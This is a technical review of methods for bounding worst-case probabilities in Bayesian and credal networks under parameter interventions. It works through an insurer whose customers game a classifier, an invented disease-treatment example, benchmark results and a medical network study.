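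Many definitions of robustness in machine learning measure how much an input must change before the prediction flips, without accounting for the fact that the change may also alter the true answer. A customer who switches cars changes the prediction and may also change the cost of a crash. The augmented network represents both effects.

The insurer needs structural interventions. Wang and colleagues explain that customers know their age and mileage when they choose how to adapt, but the original network has no arrows from those variables to the ones customers change.

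### Fooling the classifier and raising the true cost

| What customers can change | False negatives, at most | High medical cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and car model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Car model and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
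| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Both columns show shares of all customers. Without intervention, 7.2% of customers have high medical costs, and the classifier misses about a third of them. The other rows give guaranteed upper bounds, which may be higher than the true maximum.

Customers who can change their driving history do harm by fooling the classifier. It predicts a low cost for everyone whose driving history is "None", whatever their age and car, so it can miss every expensive customer. The share of expensive customers stays at 7.2%, because driving history has no causal influence on medical cost. The bound in this row is exact, because if everyone presents a history of "None", the false negatives are the 7.2% who turn out to be expensive.

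Less cushioning does harm because more customers end up with high medical costs, including some whom the classifier has labelled cheap. The predictions stay the same, because the classifier does not use cushioning as an input and cushioning does not affect any of the three features. The car model affects both the predictions, because it is a feature, and the true cost.

The company should weigh these bounds differently in its decision. Customers who want a low premium benefit from presenting a clean record, so ordinary self-interest leads to the worst case of 7.2%. The 12.9% for cushioning applies if every customer strips the protection out of their car to run up medical bills, and hardly anyone does that. Some people will buy a less protective car because it is cheaper, which moves the figure part of the way toward 12.9%. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies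 a predictor facing a "follower" who intervenes, and some of its results cover followers who aren't trying to make the predictor fail. Policyholders behave more like these followers, and the worst-case bound still covers them.

To fix the weakness shown in the table, the insurer could verify driving histories itself or refit the classifier so that a clean record no longer determines the prediction. It could then recompute the bounds.

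### Compiling the network and the rule together

This network is too large to compute even one probability by summing over all complete assignments. The standard remedy is an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum but reuses intermediate results. A parameter leaf holds an entry from one of the network's tables. An indicator leaf belongs to one value of one variable and holds 0 if that value contradicts the event whose probability we want, and 1 otherwise. A single pass from the leaves to the root computes that probability in time proportional to the number of edges.

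Wang and colleagues build one circuit for the network and the rule together:

1. Write the network as a logical formula whose satisfying assignments match the terms of the big sum, one to one.
2. Write the decision rule as a Boolean circuit and convert it into clauses of the same kind, using helper variables for the intermediate steps.
3. Join the two formulas with "and".
4. Run a compiler that rewrites the result as nested "and"s and "or"s, such that the branches of an "or" exclude one another and the branches of an "and" share no variables.
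5. Replace each "or" with a sum and each "and" with a product, and set the helper variables to 1.

Methods exist for encoding several kinds of classifier as circuits, including Bayesian network classifiers, random forests and binarized neural networks. A circuit avoids the need to write out the rule's full table, which has 65,536 rows for a rule with 16 binary features.

Compilers can normally shrink a circuit further by merging equal table entries and deleting zeros. Wang and colleagues do neither, because an intervention may change a zero or make two equal entries differ. A compiler could still do both for variables that nobody will treat as intervenable.

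The circuit must also satisfy an ordering constraint. Each sum "splits" on one variable, meaning that its branches correspond to different values of that variable. For every intervenable variable W, no sum that splits on a parent of W may lie below a sum that splits on W. For structural interventions, the constraint applies to the new parents.

### Replacing sums with maxima

Given such a circuit, the algorithm for the upper bound is an ordinary evaluation with two changes:

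1. Set each indicator leaf to 0 if it contradicts the event, and to 1 otherwise.
2. Set each parameter leaf to its table entry, except that every parameter of an intervenable variable becomes 1.
3. Work upwards. At a product, multiply the values of the branches.
4. At a sum that splits on an intervenable variable, take the largest branch. At any other sum, add the branches.
5. The value at the root is the bound.

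A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the algorithm. A quarter of an insurer's customers are young, and each customer drives either a sports car or a plain one. Car type is the only intervenable variable, and its parent is age. The rule predicts a high cost only for young drivers of sports cars.

| Customer | Share who drive this car now | Probability of high cost | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
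| Young, sports car | 0.4 of the young | 0.30 | high |
| Young, plain car | 0.6 of the young | 0.12 | low |
| Older, sports car | 0.2 of the older | 0.10 | low |
| Older, plain car | 0.8 of the older | 0.04 | low |

With the present tables, the circuit computes the probability of a false negative as

0.25 × (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.12) + 0.75 × (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.057.

The zero is there because the rule catches young drivers of sports cars, so they can't be false negatives. The sums in brackets split on the car. To get the bound, change their parameters to 1 and the sums to maxima:

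0.25 × max(0, 0.12) + 0.75 × max(0.10, 0.04) = 0.105.

The maxima also identify the worst intervention, which does harm in two ways by changing one table. Young drivers all switch to plain cars, which makes them safer but causes the rule to misclassify them. Older drivers all switch to sports cars, which raises their true cost without changing the prediction.

Now suppose somebody compiles the circuit in the wrong order, with the split on the car at the top and the split on age below it. The same algorithm then gives

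max(0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.10, 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.075.

This is too low to be an upper bound, since customers can reach 0.105. It is correct for a process that puts everyone in the same type of car regardless of age, but customers know their age and can choose a car based on it.

### Why the result cannot be too low

Some deterministic intervention reaches the maximum, by the earlier argument about corners. Wijk and colleagues show that in a circuit that splits on parents before children, the parents' values are already fixed wherever the circuit splits on W. The intervention therefore gives one branch weight 1 and the others weight 0 at the sum node for each of these splits. The algorithm takes the largest branch at the same node, so its value there is at least as high. Every number in the circuit is non-negative, so a higher value at one node never lowers the value of a node above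 it. The algorithm's result at the root is therefore at least the probability that the intervention achieves.

Structural interventions need one more step because the circuit comes from the original network, which lacks the arrows they add. Suppose customers can look at their mileage before they choose a car, and the circuit has placed the splits on mileage and car in separate factors of one product. Knowing the mileage then doesn't help them, because the best choice within the car's factor is the same for every mileage. The published proof handles this case by showing that one can rewrite any intervention to take the same branch throughout without lowering the probability of the event.

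The result can be too high because the circuit may fix the values of variables besides W's parents before it splits on W. The algorithm may then pick a different value of W depending on those variables, which a real intervener could not do without seeing them. How much this matters depends on the network's structure.

If a circuit puts parents before children for all variables, the company can use the same circuit to bound the probability of any event under parametric interventions on any set of variables. It only has to change which parameters become 1 and which sums become maxima.

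### A lower bound from best responses

An upper bound alone doesn't show whether the danger is real. Any specific intervention gives a lower bound on the maximum, because the worst case is at least as bad, so the task is to find a bad intervention.

Wang and colleagues model this as a game with one player for each row of each intervenable table. Each player chooses a value for its row, and all receive the same payoff, the probability of the bad event. The players take turns switching to their best value while the others keep theirs fixed, until no player can improve the payoff. In the toy insurer, the player for the young row switches to plain cars and the player for the older row switches to sports cars. The resulting probability is 0.105, which equals the upper bound and is therefore the exact answer.

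The procedure always stops, because every change raises the payoff and there are finitely many deterministic tables. In the worst case it may take exponentially many steps, although Wang and colleagues report nothing close to that in practice, and stopping it early still gives a valid lower bound. However, it may stop at a table that isn't the best. Suppose the event has probability 0.05 if two rows both hold their first value, 0.10 if both hold their second, and 0.02 if they differ. If the search starts from the first values, changing either row alone lowers the probability to 0.02, so it ends at 0.05. Restarting from other tables helps guard against this and takes little computation.

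### Shortcuts that miss the danger

Wang and colleagues give an example in which two simpler checks fail. A fictional insurer offers a low premium to drivers who have taken a driving class and who are either under 25 with a budget car or over 25 with a luxury car. Customers may change their car and whether they take the class. The company will tolerate a probability of at most 0.1 that a customer both has a low premium and has an accident. The true maximum, given the changes customers can make, is 0.126, which exceeds that limit.

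One shortcut considers only atomic interventions. The worst of these sends all drivers to the class and puts them all in luxury cars. It gives 0.0635, all from drivers over 25, because younger drivers in luxury cars get no discount. The remaining 0.0625 appears only if younger drivers choose budget cars while drivers over 25 choose luxury cars, which is impossible with a single setting of the car variable.

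Another shortcut is to estimate the effect of changing each table on its own and add the estimates, which gives 0.048 for the class plus 0.038 for the car, or 0.086. This misses the interaction, since a customer needs both the class and the right car to get the discount. The company would have approved the rule using either shortcut.

### As hard as MAP inference

Settling for two bounds is reasonable only if the exact answer is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues show that interventional robustness, for parametric interventions, is about as hard as MAP ("maximum a posteriori") inference. Given a set of variables and an observation, MAP inference finds the joint values of those variables that are most probable together with the observation, after summing over all other variables.

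Adding two nodes for each variable V named in a MAP query turns the query into a robustness problem. One node is a copy of V that has no parents and is controlled by the intervener. The other is a check that is true exactly when the copy equals V. The intervener tries to maximise the probability that all checks are true and the observation holds. Because the copies have no parents, he must commit to one guess for each variable. The probability that all the guesses are right is the probability of those values, so his best guesses are the answer to the MAP query. The new network is only linearly larger, and its treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables are connected, rises by at most 2.

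The opposite direction turns each row of an intervenable table into a new node without parents, which takes each value of W with equal probability. W then copies the node for its parents' current values, so choosing values for these nodes is the same as choosing a deterministic table. The toy insurer needs two new nodes, one for the young customers and one for the older ones. The MAP answer is "plain" and "sports", with a joint probability of 0.02625. Each node takes its MAP value with probability 1/2, so dividing by 1/4 gives back 0.105.

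A naive version of this gives W a parent for every row of its old table, which makes its new table exponentially larger. The published construction instead passes the candidate values through a tree of selector nodes, each of which uses one parent's value to choose between two candidates. This keeps the network's size polynomial in the size of the original tables and at most doubles its treewidth.

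MAP queries are NP-hard, as Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga note in *BayesL* (2025), so an exact method is unlikely to be fast on every network. Reading the graph causally adds no further difficulty, and any good MAP solver could in principle answer a robustness question.

### How tight the bounds are

Wang and colleagues tested both bounds on five benchmark networks, which cover insurance, printer faults (win95pts), liver disease (hepar2), sick newborns (child) and a physics tutoring system (andes). The table shows a selection of the results.

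| Network and event | Intervenable variables | Before | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance, false negative | car model, cushioning | 0.0245 | 0.1181 | 0.1276 |
| insurance, false negative | six variables | 0.0245 | 0.3275 | 0.3433 |
| insurance, false positive | the same six | 0.1981 | 0.9123 | 0.9130 |
| win95pts, false negative | nine variables | 0.2106 | 0.2163 | 0.2191 |
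| hepar2, false negative | alcoholism | 0.0367 | 0.0945 | 0.0945 |
| child, false positive | three variables | 0.1629 | 0.1717 | 0.2009 |
| andes, false negative | four variables | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 |

The six insurance variables are socio-economic status, risk aversion, theft, mileage, car model and cushioning. Their tables hold 248 parameters and allow about 10³⁶ different interventions, which is too many to try. The bounds still determine the worst case to within 1.6 percentage points. An intervention set this broad covers a change of clientele as well as gaming by existing customers, and in the worst case it makes more than nine in ten customers false positives.

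The tests for car model and cushioning also include a structural set, in which customers know many other things about themselves. Its upper bound is 0.1297, which matches the 13.0% in the case study, and its lower bound is 0.1181, the same as for the parametric set. The company can therefore conclude that the true worst case for this pair is between 11.8% and 13.0%. The search found no way for customers to profit from the extra information, but one may still exist.

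The paper's main text describes the gaps as "small or nonexistent", which is fair for insurance, win95pts and hepar2, but the appendix reports larger gaps for child and andes. On child, the worst intervention found raises the false positive probability by less than one percentage point, while the upper bound allows an increase of nearly four. On andes, the search found nothing worse than the original network, and the upper bound is 80% above the original network's false positive probability, so the bounds do not show whether these interventions do any harm. The gap on andes is partly due to the circuit. Compiling it with a full parents-before-children order was too computationally demanding, so Wang and colleagues enforced the order only for the intervenable variables, which tends to give looser bounds.

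### What the ordering costs

Evaluating the bounds took at most a few seconds per run. Nearly all the computation is in compiling the circuit, which the ordering constraint can make much larger.

| Network | Edges without ordering | Edges with ordering | Growth | Compile time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | 167,121 | 794,267 | 5 times | 0.5 s to 4 s |
| hepar2 | 8,096,874 | 123,108,407 | 15 times | 49 s to 73 s |
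| win95pts | 1,210,072 | 52,266,950 | 43 times | 3 s to 77 s |
| andes (partial ordering) | 24,787,127 | 60,865,146 | 2.5 times | 272 s to 778 s |

Also allowing for structural interventions brings the insurance circuit to 1.27 million edges and hardly changes the hepar2 circuit. The decision rule can also make a circuit larger. The win95pts circuit has 17,682 edges without a rule, and a rule with 16 features makes it 68 times larger, far less than the 65,536-fold increase one might expect from a naive encoding. The insurer's three-feature rule makes the circuit smaller, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lucky choice of order by the compiler.

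In theory, compile time grows exponentially with treewidth. The treewidth for win95pts with its rule and ordering is 58, and 2⁵⁸ is about 3 × 10¹⁷, so a circuit of 52 million edges is far smaller than the theory guarantees. This is encouraging, but it depends on structure that these networks happen to have. All the rules tested used between 3 and 16 features, so the results don't show how a rule with hundreds would fare.

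For the six insurance variables, an exact sensitivity analysis, which differentiates the network's polynomial with respect to combinations of parameters, would need around ten million passes through the circuit. Computing the upper bound takes one pass through a circuit about five times as big, once that circuit has been built.

### Checking named changes, and other work since 2021

Wang and colleagues published these results in August 2021, and Wijk and colleagues extended the method to partly known tables the following year.

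BayesL, the logic that Nicoletti and colleagues designed for querying and verifying Bayesian networks, lets a user specify a property and a change to a probability table, such as setting one entry to 0.9. The tool rescales the rest of the row so it still sums to one, runs ordinary inference on the altered network, and reports whether the property holds. Users can chain several changes, but each query still concerns one altered network. On the win95pts network, for example, the tool confirms that if the probability of a corrupted data file were 0.9, the printing application would still work with probability at least 0.995, given that a network printer produces no output.

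This tool is better for an insurer who already knows how customers will respond, because it gives the exact consequence of that response instead of a worst case. It can't replace a bound when the response is unknown, because somebody would have to write a query for each of the 10³⁶ interventions. Nicoletti and colleagues also test the insurance network with 25 queries about accidents, theft and costs, but none of the queries changes a table.

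One of their examples shows how little a single check can reveal. In a small network about students, the query raises the probability that an intelligent student gets a high grade in a difficult course to 0.9, then checks whether a student with a high grade has at least a 0.7 probability of a strong recommendation letter. The tool returns "true". But the letter depends only on the grade here, so no change to the table for grades could have affected the answer. Computing the lowest and highest answers over all tables for the grade would have shown this, because the two would have been equal.

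BayesL includes MAP queries, so a user who first added the row-choosing nodes from the reduction above could use one to find the worst intervention. Most of the reported queries finished within a second, but a MAP query about two variables in a medical network with 1,041 variables took 152 seconds, and a query for the most probable values of all the variables ran out of memory.

All of these methods take the causal graph as given. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the case in which several causal models fit the same observations. Its method performs interventions to rule out candidates until the remaining ones predict the same result for every admissible intervention within a chosen budget. Those predictions are correct if the true model was among the original candidates. The method needs a finite list of admissible interventions,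 and its worst-case complexity is exponential.

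## A treatment rule when the mix of disease strains is unknown

The insurer's bounds apply when each table is either exactly right or completely arbitrary. Wijk and colleagues extended the circuit method to tables known to within a margin, and they explain it with a fictional disease that has three strains. Only strain 3 is severe enough to need an expensive treatment. Doctors cannot observe the strain, only whether a patient has symptoms and whether a test is positive. They treat the patient if the symptoms and test result agree, including when there are no symptoms and the test is negative.

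| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | anything | anything | at most 0.1 |
| Probability of a positive test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability of symptoms | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The rule suits these numbers, though it sounds perverse. Patients with strain 1 usually test positive but have no symptoms, while those with strain 2 usually have symptoms but test negative. At the midpoints of the intervals, doctors treat 23% of patients with each mild strain and 50% of those with the severe one.

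In the network, the strain S has arrows to the test R and the symptoms V, and both have arrows to the treatment T. Each row of the table above reflects a different kind of knowledge. Doctors understand the test well, so its row is exact. They have seen too few patients to know the symptom rates exactly, so the table gives intervals for them. The mix of strains differs between places and seasons, so the only restriction on it is a 10% cap on the severe strain.

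### The maximum marginal probability problem

The question is how often a patient can have the severe strain and go untreated. Wijk and colleagues call this type of question the maximum marginal probability problem. Given a network N, a credal set C for its parameters and an event e, find

MARmax(N, C, e) = max P_Θ(e), over all parameters Θ in C.

As in any credal network, each row has its own credal set. If every row is either exact or vacuous, this problem is the same as the insurer's. Minimising instead gives the lowest probability.

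The method starts with the same kind of arithmetic circuit as before, compiled so that it splits on parents before children. The table entries are leaves in that circuit, and the entries of one row may be far apart, which makes it awkward to enforce a condition such as "these two numbers add up to one and the first is at most 0.8". Wijk and colleagues therefore move the entries onto the circuit's branches. Because the circuit has already split on a variable's parents, exactly one row of the variable's table applies at each split on that variable. The compiler writes that row's entries on the branches of the split as weights and deletes the old leaves. The result is a sum-product network, a circuit in which the sums carry weights.

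A credal sum-product network, which Mauá, Cozman and two co-authors introduced in 2017, allows the weights at each sum to vary within a credal set, independently of the weights at every other sum. This independence makes the maximum easy to compute. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves, multiplying at each product and choosing the weights at each sum that give the highest total for the branch values already found. When the weights are given as intervals, the best choice is to give every branch its minimum weight and then distribute the remaining weight to the branches with the highest values first. An exact row has only one possible set of weights, while a vacuous row puts all its weight on the branch with the highest value, as in the insurer's algorithm. The running time is proportional to the size of the circuit multiplied by the time for one of these small optimisations.

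The compiled circuit does not quite fit this description. One row of a table can appear at several sums, and its weights must be the same at all of them because they are the same probabilities. Wijk and colleagues drop that requirement, which turns a hard problem into an easy one. Every network in the original credal family still satisfies the remaining conditions, so the maximum over the enlarged family is an outer bound, at least as high as the true maximum.

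### Deriving 0.07

Wijk and colleagues compile the example in the order strain, test, symptoms, treatment. Only the severe branch can contribute to the event, and the best weight for it is the largest allowed, 0.1. Below it the circuit splits on the test, with weight 0.5 on each side. After a positive test, the patient goes untreated if there are no symptoms, so the worst symptom rate is the lowest allowed, 0.4, and the probability of no treatment is 0.6. After a negative test, the patient goes untreated if there are symptoms, so the worst rate is the highest allowed, 0.8. The bound is

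0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07.

This calculation uses two symptom rates for the same strain, 0.4 and 0.8, although the network has only one. Call that single rate v. A severe patient goes untreated with probability

0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v = 0.5,

so v cancels out, and the exact maximum is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bound is two-fifths too high. All of the excess comes from letting one probability take two values at once.

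Ordering the variables as strain, symptoms, test, treatment removes it. This order is equally valid for the compiler because the test and the symptoms do not influence each other. The circuit then splits on symptoms only once under the severe strain, before it has fixed the test result. Whether or not the patient has symptoms, the test result disagrees with the symptoms with probability 0.5. Both branches therefore have the value 0.5, so no choice of weights can change the total, and the algorithm returns 0.05.

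Every admissible order gives a valid upper bound, so one can try several and keep the smallest, though it may still exceed the exact maximum. Suppose the severe strain's probability of a positive test were also uncertain, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The exact maximum would be 0.056, reached when the test is positive 40% of the time and symptoms appear 80% of the time. Only two orders are possible. Splitting on the test first gives a bound of 0.072, and splitting on symptoms first gives 0.06.

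The excess also depends on the event. For unneeded treatment in the original example, the exact maximum is 0.32, and the order that gave 0.07 for untreated severe cases gives 0.33. Patients with a mild strain nearly always get the same test result, so letting the symptom rate depend on the result makes little difference.

### When the looser bound is the right one

Wijk and colleagues prove exactly how loose the bound is. Take the order σ that the compiler used and enlarge the network as for structural interventions, but with an arrow from every variable to every later one. If the probability of C = 0 given A = 0 was between 0.3 and 0.8, for example, and B becomes a second parent of C, then it is still between 0.3 and 0.8 for each value of B, but it may now be 0.3 for one value and 0.8 for the other. Write N⁺ and C⁺ for the enlarged network and its credal set, and S for the credal sum-product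 network. Then

MARmax(S, C, e) = MARmax(N⁺, C⁺, e).

The proof multiplies the circuit out into a tree that splits on every variable in turn. Each sum in the tree has a complete history of earlier values above it, so it corresponds to one row of the enlarged network. When several parts of the compact circuit share a sum, the tree contains several copies of it. The branch values at one copy equal those at another multiplied by a constant, so the same weights are best for every copy. Letting the weights differ between copies therefore gains nothing, and the two maxima are equal.

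The bound is thus exact for an intervener who sees every earlier variable in the order before choosing a row and must stay within the credal sets. In the example, 0.07 is the right answer if something can alter a patient's symptoms after the test result is known. This can happen without malice, since patients told they tested positive may take something for their fever, and those told they tested negative may go back to work and get worse.

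A hospital that monitors only the overall symptom rate among severe patients would not notice such a process. Half of these patients test positive, so symptom rates of 0.4 and 0.8 average out to 0.6, the midpoint of the original interval. To detect the process, the hospital would have to compare patients who tested positive with those who tested negative.

Picking the smallest bound over many orders is safe only if the rows cannot react to other variables. A hospital that reports 0.05 when symptoms respond to test results understates the risk. If the hospital knows which variables the process can observe, it should choose an order that puts them before the variables the process can change.

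### What a bound of 5% does not cover

The 5% figure is a share of all patients, and it is low only because the cap makes severe cases rare. Half of the patients with the severe strain go untreated, whatever the symptom rate. Without the cap, an outbreak entirely of strain 3 would leave 50% of all patients wrongly untreated. Treating nobody would miss 10% of patients at worst, so the rule halves the number of missed cases but treats up to 32% of patients unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable is a medical question, but before deciding, a hospital should see the share of severe cases left untreated (50%) as well as the share of all patients (5%).

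The guarantee also depends on the true parameters lying within the credal sets, and somebody has to choose those sets. Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues (2020), in *Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams*, describe a standard recipe called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If a value occurred n times in N cases, its probability lies between

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s),

where s is the number of cases that the prior counts for. With s = 2, three severe patients, two of whom had symptoms, give exactly the interval from 0.4 to 0.8. Eight patients with each mild strain, one symptomatic in the first group and seven in the second, give the other two intervals. Nobody should feel confident about a symptom rate after seeing three patients, so intervals from this recipe can be too narrow to support a guarantee.

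Wijk and colleagues suggest confidence intervals instead, but the more intervals a network has, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true value. If a network has 100 rows with independent 95% confidence intervals, the chance that all 100 contain the true value is about 0.6%. A bound that needs every interval to hold would therefore need much wider intervals.

Mattei and colleagues avoid the relaxation by using the circuit as the model. They learn interval weights for a logical circuit directly from data, so each sum has its own weights and there are no equalities to drop. The upper and lower probabilities of an observation can then be computed exactly in polynomial time. Bounds on conditional probabilities may still be too wide if more than one route through the circuit leads to the same node, though a quick check can detect this. However, a weight deep in the circuit no longer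 corresponds to a mechanism such as "how strain 3 causes symptoms", so it is harder to express what an intervener may change.

### Results on benchmark networks

Wijk and colleagues tested the method on CREPO, a public collection of 960 queries about 377 small to moderately large credal networks. They also ran 100 random queries on hepar2, the 70-variable liver disease network from the insurance experiments, after adding a decision rule and letting every parameter vary by up to 0.1 in either direction.

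An exact algorithm solved 768 of the CREPO queries and ran out of memory (16 GB) on the other 192. For the solved queries, the table gives the average difference from the true maximum. For all other queries, the true maximum is unknown, so the table gives the average difference from the best upper bound.

| Method | Relation to the true maximum | CREPO, 768 solved | CREPO, 192 unsolved | hepar2 |
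|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact variable elimination | equal | 0 | out of memory | out of memory |
| ApproxLP | never above | −0.0523 | −0.0529 | out of memory |
| Greedy search from the circuit | never above | −0.0432 | −0.0742 | −0.0917 |
| Circuit bound, one order | never below | +0.0018 | +0.0220 | best bound |
| Circuit bound, best of 30 orders | never below | +0.0015 | best bound | no result |

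The greedy search turns the circuit's answer into an actual member of the credal family. Where the relaxation has given one row several values, the search picks one, then tries the others and keeps any change that raises the probability. In the treatment example, it would choose a symptom rate of 0.4 or 0.8, and either choice gives a probability of 0.05. The exact maximum may not be reachable this way, and the search can also stop at a local maximum.

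The circuit bound exceeded the exact value by only 0.0018 on average. It took 2 milliseconds per query plus 6 for compiling, while the exact algorithm took 626 milliseconds. Trying 30 orders improved the bound by only 0.0003 and took longer than solving the problem exactly. On the unsolved queries, the extra orders helped more, lowering the bound by 0.022 on average.

It is less certain how tight the bounds are on those harder queries. ApproxLP falls 0.0529 short of the best upper bound there, and it fell 0.0523 short of the true value on the solved queries. If its error is about the same on both, that error accounts for nearly all of the gap, and the upper bound is close to exact. The harder queries could well be harder for ApproxLP too, in which case the upper bound would be even closer.

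The abstract's statement that the bound is "often near tight" is well supported for small networks but unproven for hepar2, where the upper and lower bounds are more than nine percentage points apart on average and no other method produced a result to compare them with. Wang and colleagues had found no gap on this network when only the table for alcoholism could change. Letting every parameter change gives the relaxation many more rows that can take several values at once. A margin of 0.1 is also large for rare conditions, since it lets a probability of 0.01 become anything from 0 to 0.11. After 287 seconds of compiling, the upper bound took 4 seconds to compute and the lower bound took 429.

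All the differences are averages, so a method could be exact on most queries and badly off on a few. A user who cares about one particular query should compute both bounds for it.

### Which algorithms give guarantees

The direction of an algorithm's error matters as much as its size. ApproxLP, which solves linear programs, always returns a probability that some member of the credal family attains, so its interval is an inner bound. It can prove that a rule is dangerous but not that it is safe. The circuit bound is an outer bound, so it can prove that a rule is safe but not that it is dangerous.

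Exact variable elimination proves both, but it must track the extreme points of the credal sets and soon runs out of memory. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 2U algorithm (1998) is also exact and takes polynomial time, but it requires every variable to have two values and the graph to be a polytree. A credal set over two values is a single interval, while one over three values is a region in a triangle and can have many corners. Even the small treatment example fails both conditions, since the strain has three values and the arrows from strain to treatment form a loop through the test and the symptoms.

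*Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) shows where efficient algorithms can exist. The general problem is NP^PP-hard, which roughly means searching among exponentially many candidates when evaluating even one is a hard counting problem. The restricted cases for the kind of credal network used here are as follows.

| Network and query | Difficulty |
|---|---|
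| Naive Bayes network | polynomial |
| Tree, nothing observed | polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, query about the last state | polynomial |
| Polytree, two values per variable | polynomial |
| Tree, with observations | NP-hard |
| Polytree, up to three values per variable | NP-hard |

The problem is NP-hard even in a tree where only one variable has three values and all the others have two.

De Campos and Cozman showed in 2005 that, unless P = NP, no efficient approximation algorithm can guarantee a maximum error, even on polytrees. This is why there is no guarantee on how far the circuit bound may exceed the true value. The exception is networks in which both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded. For these, an algorithm can reach any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the network and the inverse of the permitted error.

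Mauá and colleagues explain that any credal network can be rewritten so that the only uncertain variables are vacuous and have no parents. In the treatment example, such a variable would be a two-position switch that sets the severe strain's symptom rate to 0.4 or 0.8. If the circuit splits on all the switches before anything else, the bound is exact, because no switch's position can depend on the patient. But the circuit may then have to distinguish every combination of positions, and 100 switches have about 10³⁰ combinations. The relaxation leaves each choice until later, which keeps the circuit small but allows a switch's position to depend on the patient, so the bound may not be exact.

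### Two coins and a weaker idea of independence

Some researchers would accept part of that extra dependence as legitimate. The credal networks in this case assume strong independence, which requires the variables to be independent in the ordinary sense under every extreme distribution of the joint set. A weaker notion, epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning one variable leaves the set of possible distributions for the other unchanged, although the true distribution may still change within that set.

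Mauá and colleagues use an example of Walley's that amounts to two coins, each landing heads with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Under strong independence, the probability that both land the same way up is between 0.5 and 0.52. If each coin is only epistemically irrelevant to the other, it is between 5/11 and 5/9, or about 0.455 and 0.556. The circuit relaxation, with one coin before the other, gives 0.45 to 0.56. This interval is slightly wider because the second coin's probability of heads can depend on the first coin's result, but the first coin's probability of heads, given the second's result, is not required to stay between 0.5 and 0.6.

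The choice also affects speed. Inference in trees with observations becomes solvable in polynomial time under epistemic irrelevance, so an analyst who cannot rule out hidden dependence between mechanisms may get a faster algorithm by allowing for it. However, inference in polytrees with three-valued variables remains NP-hard under both notions.

### Belief functions on chains

Belief functions are another way to get outer bounds quickly. They assign probability to sets of values as well as to single values. A mass of 0.2 on the set {red, green} means that a probability of 0.2 is split between red and green in an unknown proportion. The belief in an event is the total mass on sets contained in it, and serves as a lower probability. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) tested this on chains, networks in which each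 variable influences only the next. Exact answers are easy to compute for chains, so the researchers could measure how much precision the bounds lose.

One example is an urn of 100 balls, of which 6 to 33 are red, 10 to 42 green, 15 to 32 blue and 25 to 58 yellow. Somebody draws a ball and tosses a coin of the same colour, which lands heads with probability at least 0.8 for red, 0.6 for green, 0.4 for blue and 0.2 for yellow. The lowest possible probability of heads is 0.328. It occurs when the urn holds as many yellow balls as allowed and then as many blue ones as will fit, which gives 58 yellow, 26 blue, 10 green and 6 red. The simpler belief-function method gives 0.253, and a version that tailors the masses to the query gives 0.286.

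The loss comes from how the method handles mass on a set of several colours. It multiplies the coins' lower probabilities, which for all four colours gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.04. But the probability of heads is at least 0.2 whatever the ball's colour.

With randomly drawn intervals and two values per variable, the bounds were 19% wider than the exact interval after one step and about 40% wider after many. With five values, the bounds along a longer chain were about twice as wide. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the method is often too imprecise to be practical, except for binary chains and the tailored version. The tailored version did better on narrow intervals, where its bounds were almost never more than three times as wide as the widest input interval allowed. A careless choice of masses can even make the result unsafe. In one example, it gives a lower bound of 0.54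 when the true minimum is 0.52.

The tightness theorem implies that the circuit relaxation would give exact answers to these queries. The relaxation lets each row depend on the whole history, but in a chain only the current value affects what happens next. The best choice given the whole history is therefore also the best choice given the current value alone, so the circuit bound on the probability of the last variable is exact.

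### The software on a published medical network

The treatment example is invented, and the benchmark tests measure accuracy, so neither shows whether the bounds are useful to a doctor. In *Bayesian Network Models of Causal Interventions in Healthcare Decision Making*, Velikzhanin, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022) looked for published medical networks on which to run the 2021 software. That version is for tables that are either exact or arbitrary. They collected more than a thousand papers from three databases and reviewed 34. In over 90% of cases, the model or the data were unavailable.

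All the reported experiments use one network, which other researchers had built to predict whether endometrial cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. The variable open to intervention is adjuvant therapy, additional treatment that usually follows surgery. An unknown process may replace the policy doctors use to assign it.

| Event | What may change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the lymph nodes | adjuvant therapy | 60% (9% now) |
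| Classifier misses cancer in the lymph nodes | adjuvant therapy | 0.1% |
| Recurrence of the cancer | adjuvant therapy | 38% |
| Survival for five years | adjuvant therapy and recurrence | 100% |

The second row is the most useful. The classifier flags a patient when the predicted risk exceeds 5%, and if the network is right, no therapy policy can make it miss more than one patient in a thousand. Velikzhanin and colleagues suggest that this is because several of its inputs, such as tumour proteins, are effects of the spread, so they still indicate it when the rate changes. They do not report how often the classifier raises false alarms, which could be common with a threshold as low as 5%.

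Velikzhanin and colleagues interpret the 60% as the harm that a bad policy may do, but they report no lower bound, so they haven't shown that any policy comes close to it. They interpret the 100% bound on survival as a sign that there may be much room for improvement, but every probability is at most 100%, so this bound is uninformative. It also comes from letting the process set recurrence directly, which no doctor can do.

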